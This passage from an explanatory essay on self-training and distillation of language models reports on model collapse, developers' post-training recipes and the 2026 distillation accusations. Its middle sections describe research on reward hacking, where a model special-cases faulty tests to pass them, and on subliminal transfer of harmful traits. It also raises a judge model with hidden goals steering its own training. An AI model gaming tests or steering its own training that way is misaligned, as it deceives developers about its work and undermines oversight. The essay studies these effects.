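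Real data can prevent this. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when each generation trains on all the real and generated data so far, instead of only the newest output. For linear regression they proved that the test error after n generations is

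E · n if new data replace the old,

at most E · π²/6 if the data accumulate,

where E is the error after the first generation. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large with replacement and at most 1.64 times as large with accumulation. Their experiments with small language models agreed. Accumulation also means training on an ever larger dataset, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

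Neither study used guided or filtered samples, so neither is good evidence about one round of training on samples that are both. They are more relevant to a developer who repeatedly trains each model on the previous model's answers and discards the older data.

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* comes closer to that case because it repeated a guided method without filtering the answers. In its first version, LLaMA-2-7B answered 2,500 new prompts in each of three rounds, always with the same five worked examples in its prompt. Only two of those examples had the form of the stock disclaimer "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to", but by the third round 60.4% of the model's outputs resembled it.

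The researchers then wrote 48 more varied examples and drew four at random for each batch. The share of disclaimers fell to 23.4%. They attribute the drop to variety, but they had also reduced the share of refusals among the examples from 40% to about 10% and made the refusals more informative. Disclaimers were still more than twice as common in the output as in the examples. Some of these disclaimers were probably correct, since the prompts came from a dataset designed partly around questions that a fixed model can't answer.

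The decline in later rounds affected writing more than multiple-choice scores. In a seven-round run, answers eventually became shorter, and on one test the model's probability of ending its answer immediately rose from 8.4% to 28.6% in the fifth round. Scores on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness did not fall. A developer who tracks only multiple-choice scores could therefore miss that a model's own answers are becoming short and repetitive.

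The paper also reports that the model's 100 least likely tokens lost about two-thirds of their probability over the seven rounds. This is weak evidence of lost variety, because their combined probability started below one in a trillion. The disclaimers and shorter answers are stronger evidence.

### Faults that a filter misses or prefers

Some researchers already worried in 2022 that self-generated feedback would amplify a model's flaws. If a model has a blind spot, it may make a mistake, approve the mistake as a judge and then train on it. A model with hidden goals could use its role as a judge to influence its own training. Experiments at the time had found more benefit than harm, but these researchers argued that this might not last, and that people should make the final judgements with models assisting them.

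Training on majority votes, for example, strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, samples nine times, and trains on the more common answer. If it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer wins the vote 73% of the time, and the same is true of the right answer. Average accuracy may improve while the model becomes more confident in its misconceptions, much as Llama 2 became less truthful when its untrained judge ranked its answers.

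How fast a fault grows depends on the filter, and a slight bias toward faulty answers that is easy to overlook in one round becomes serious over many. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain some fault, and the filter accepts 60% of the faulty answers and 50% of the others, perhaps because the faulty ones sound more confident. If the model learns each training set exactly, the share of faulty answers rises to 2.4% after one round, 11% after ten and 44% after twenty. A filter that accepted only 5% of the faulty answers would reduce the share to 0.2% in the first round.

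### Traits left over from a removed guide

A single round can still do harm if the guide itself encourages bad behaviour. The LessWrong post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tested this with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each had one incorrect test case, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. With a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat in this way, the model cheated 28% of the time.

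They then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They deleted the system prompt and trained the model on these answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training, although none of its training answers contained a cheat. Training on the same answers with the system prompt left in made it cheat less.

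The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. About half of the examples mentioned the test cases, and in 32% the model said it intended to pass them. In one, the model has to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It notices that a test expects the wrong answer, considers adding a condition to pass that test, and then writes the correct function. A filter that checks only the code accepts this example, so the model learns to think about cheating without being asked.

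The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, deleting the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. Since the effect also appeared in other models, it probably doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up.

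The experiment is small, and the researchers tested the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

Deleting a guide before training is supposed to make the model behave as if the guide were still there, and in this case the guide encouraged cheating, which makes the result less surprising. The reasoning models that stopped checking their work after training with a solution in view are a milder example. A developer who uses a guide to provoke bad behaviour, then keeps only the good answers, may therefore still get some of the bad behaviour. Filtering the reasoning as well as the final answer should help, though it would not catch a trait that leaves no visible trace.

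### Hidden traits in unrelated data

Some traits can pass through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano in its system prompt that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained the original GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

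Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none before training.

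The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about small updates. Let Δ be the small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of η, one step of imitation changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

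Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. Learning to imitate the teacher on number lists therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects too. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its J is different. The theorem covers only one tiny step, so it makes the experimental results less surprising but doesn't predict the size of the effects.

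This complicates the case for training on data from the model's own family. In the reasoning experiments, text from a closely related model did less damage than text from an unrelated one. But a closely related teacher is also the most likely to pass on a trait that no filter can detect. If the teacher is the unchanged model with the plain prompt, Δ is zero and it has no new trait to pass on. The risk comes from teachers altered by a guide or earlier training, which include most of the models that write data for self-alignment. Developers therefore need to test the model that writes the data, under the guide it will use, as well as filter its output.

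## What developers' training records show

Most developers that publish their recipes use both kinds of training, usually starting with demonstrations from a stronger model and then training on the new model's own samples. Their reports are good evidence of what they did but rarely of why it worked, because a new model usually differs from the last in data, size and training settings at once.

### Small models taught by a stronger reasoner

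The best practical case for imitation comes from smaller models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned these students, which were Qwen and Llama models, using about 800,000 examples. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists scores for several of the students and for the standard chat models of the same size and family. In each pair below, the student comes first.

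| Model family | AIME 2024 (maths) | IFEval (instructions) | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 / 6.3 | 59.0 / 75.0 | 21.5 / 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 / 15.2 | 72.6 / 81.0 | 49.5 / 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6 / 18.8 | 72.5 / 79.5 | 53.5 / 62.8 |

R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, so the two larger students came close to their teacher. They probably gained so much because they learned to reason at length before answering, which the chat models don't do. The students did worse than the chat models at following instructions and using tools, but they hadn't started from those chat models, so they may have lacked the relevant training rather than lost abilities.

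Training on OpenThoughts-3, a public dataset of reasoning problems with answers by the Qwen team's QwQ-32B, gives similar results. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 of the dataset's prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. The score rose quickly at first, but after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts it rose only with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts.

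These gains are hard to reconcile with a general claim that copying a stronger model does harm, but they fit the narrower arguments better. A maths solution mostly demonstrates a procedure that the student model can check and reuse, whereas a demonstration of an unknown fact gives it no such procedure. The datasets that produced these gains were also far larger than the few thousand long solutions that lowered accuracy in some of the experiments on small models.

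### Reinforcement learning and distillation from the same start

The Qwen team compared RL with on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model as ways to improve an 8B student that had already trained on larger models' answers. Both runs used only maths and coding problems. The figures in brackets are the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
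|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on larger models' answers | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | not given |
| The same, then RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation raised scores more than RL did on every test and used about a tenth of the GPU hours. It also slightly raised the share of AIME problems solved within 64 attempts, but that gain amounts to one extra problem per 30-problem exam.

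Both methods trained the model on its own samples, so comparing them doesn't show whether doing so helps, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence that it does. Distillation also used a better model to score each token. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude the time spent training that better model, and a developer whose best model is the one it is training can't use this method.

Thinking Machines came closer to comparing training on a model's own samples with training on copied answers. It raised its 60% model to 70% with on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts. It calculated that this took about a ninth of the compute of further SFT if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them. Both ratios depend on the two-million-prompt estimate for SFT, since nobody ran that larger job.

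A second experiment suggests why distillation takes so little compute. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model, which caught up in under ten steps. The company interprets this to mean that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that once one model has found it, another can learn it without repeating the search.

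The method doesn't always work on other models. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), standard on-policy distillation substantially lowered the maths, coding and science scores of Gemma4-E4B-it, a Google model that had already been post-trained.

### Demonstrations first

Qwen3's largest models went through four stages of post-training:

1. SFT on reasoning answers, mainly from QwQ-32B, after the team had removed wrong answers, guesses and heavy repetition.
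2. RL on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. SFT to let one model answer either with or without visible reasoning.
4. RL on more than 20 kinds of general task.

The team used as few examples and training steps as it could in the first stage, so that the model would learn the basic patterns of reasoning and still have room to improve through RL. In the second stage, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps. For the third stage, the team switched to reasoning answers generated by the stage-two model itself. The team said this was to avoid damaging the model's performance with more SFT.

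The developer gives the same reason for that switch as the research on forgetting does, which is rare. Its report doesn't show that the precaution worked, because it has no matching run with outside answers.

The usual explanation for training on demonstrations first is that SFT can make a model produce text it would otherwise almost never sample. RL and on-policy distillation mostly change how often a model does things it already does, so they work best when the model already produces the desired behaviour at least occasionally. Thinking Machines gives this reason for its own training sequence, and found that distillation needed much larger batches when the teacher's usual behaviour was unlike the student's.

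Other developers use the same order. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes an agent model called ROME, presents SFT as a way to base RL on behaviour that is already reliable. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) puts SFT first, on-policy distillation second and RL last. Its SFT stage makes about one pass through each dataset, partly to keep the model's answers varied.

Muse Glimmer's SFT data mix "synthetic and human-generated" answers. The label "synthetic" is common in developers' reports, but it doesn't specify whether the answers came from the model itself, an older model in the same family or a competitor's model.

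### Distillation as a repair

Developers also use on-policy distillation to undo damage from their own RL. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports that training for one goal after another gradually eroded earlier skills. The final stage therefore uses saved copies of the model from the earlier stages as teachers, each for prompts from its own training set. Thinking Machines repaired its company assistant in much the same way. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose developers combined staged RL with on-policy distillation across several domains.

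The need for a repair stage qualifies the finding that RL causes little forgetting. The controlled experiments usually trained a small model on one task or a few. Commercial models go through several long stages with different rewards, and small losses can add up. Qwen3-32B's AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 over the last two stages, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.4 to 65.7. The Qwen team suspected that broader training had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss to make it more versatile.

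### A developer that avoids other companies' models

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a large reasoning model trained without distillation from any third party. The company used no text from language models in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated text from the web data it collected. It also skipped the usual first stage, starting RL from a model that had not been trained on any worked reasoning traces, with a prompt to think before answering.

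Training a model on its own samples only works on problems the model sometimes solves. For each problem, Microsoft's software first drew 16 answers from the model and continued only if roughly one to twelve were correct. A problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 2% chance of passing this test. Microsoft therefore needed a strong pretrained model and a very large supply of problems to start, and it collected more than five million in maths, science and related subjects.

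Microsoft used SFT on its own models' answers. When an RL run became unstable, or a better pretrained model was ready, the company trained a fresh model on answers saved from the earlier run. It calls this self-distillation, although the data are off-policy and, when the pretrained model is new, arguably come from a different model. About a million answers were enough to match the earlier model. Answers from several late points in the run worked better than answers from the final model alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

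A training set that included answers with wrong results worked about as well as one with only correct answers. These answers came from a model that RL had already improved, so even its failed attempts may have shown a better way of working than the fresh model had. The result may therefore be consistent with the point that a model learns from its own samples only through a guide or a filter.

The method could weaken the fresh model's ability to handle long texts, especially when the saved answers were short, so Microsoft mixed in earlier training data. Microsoft later merged three specialist models by SFT on their answers and finished with a short round of RL. Reasoning slowly got worse during that round unless the company kept some maths and coding problems in the training data and allowed very long answers.

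Even the RL was only approximately on-policy. To keep thousands of chips busy, the software trained the model on answers up to 40 updates old and discarded anything older. Large-scale training evidently works with somewhat stale answers, as the smaller experiments with saved RL answers also suggested.

Microsoft gives two main reasons for not training on other companies' outputs. The first is that imitation is faster but produces a model that is less robust and harder to steer. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* adds that an imitating model is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. The second reason is control over the data, since a developer that can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand its behaviour.

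The first reason is a design principle, not an experimental result. The second is easier to accept, and it also suits a company selling to businesses that care where training data come from. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so outside demonstrations are not essential for strong reasoning, at least for a company that could put 4,864 chips on a single RL job. The model trailed several Chinese open-weight models on other tests, such as GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 84.2% and DeepSeek V4 scored 90.1%. These scores don't show whether avoiding outside demonstrations made the model any better.

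### The 2026 distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, violated the American companies' terms of use, and probably happened with the Chinese government's knowledge (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The accused companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

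China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

The two governments also disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. The US agencies said Chinese companies had extracted restricted capabilities from American models, while the Chinese foreign ministry, Chan reports, credited the progress to the country's own technological strength.

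Training reports can't settle how much developers copied from other companies' models, since a developer that broke another company's terms would have little reason to list the data. Outside tests are suggestive at best. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found statistical signs of possible copying in some models, including DeepSeek-R1, but treats results for models with undisclosed training data as diagnostic, not conclusive. If copying explains much of the Chinese models' progress, imitation is a very effective way to gain capability, but its effect on a model's honesty would still be an open question.

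### Missing measurements

Developers rarely publish hallucination scores, or measurements of post-training shift, broken down by the source of the training answers. The Qwen team came fairly close with an in-house test of whether a model recognises questions with false premises and avoids making up an answer. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B scored 50.4 after the first round of RL, 61.3 after the SFT stage that followed and 68.1 after the final RL. But that SFT stage mixed the model's own reasoning with other answers from unspecified sources, so readers can't tell from the scores which of them helped.

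Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 directly for honesty, with the highest reward for a confident correct answer, a neutral one for abstaining and the largest penalty for a confident false answer. The model scored 31 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, compared with 29 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in almost everything, so the comparison is weak evidence about training data. Thinking Machines provides rare, more useful evidence by reporting instruction following under different training mixtures, but its figures cover a single 8B model.
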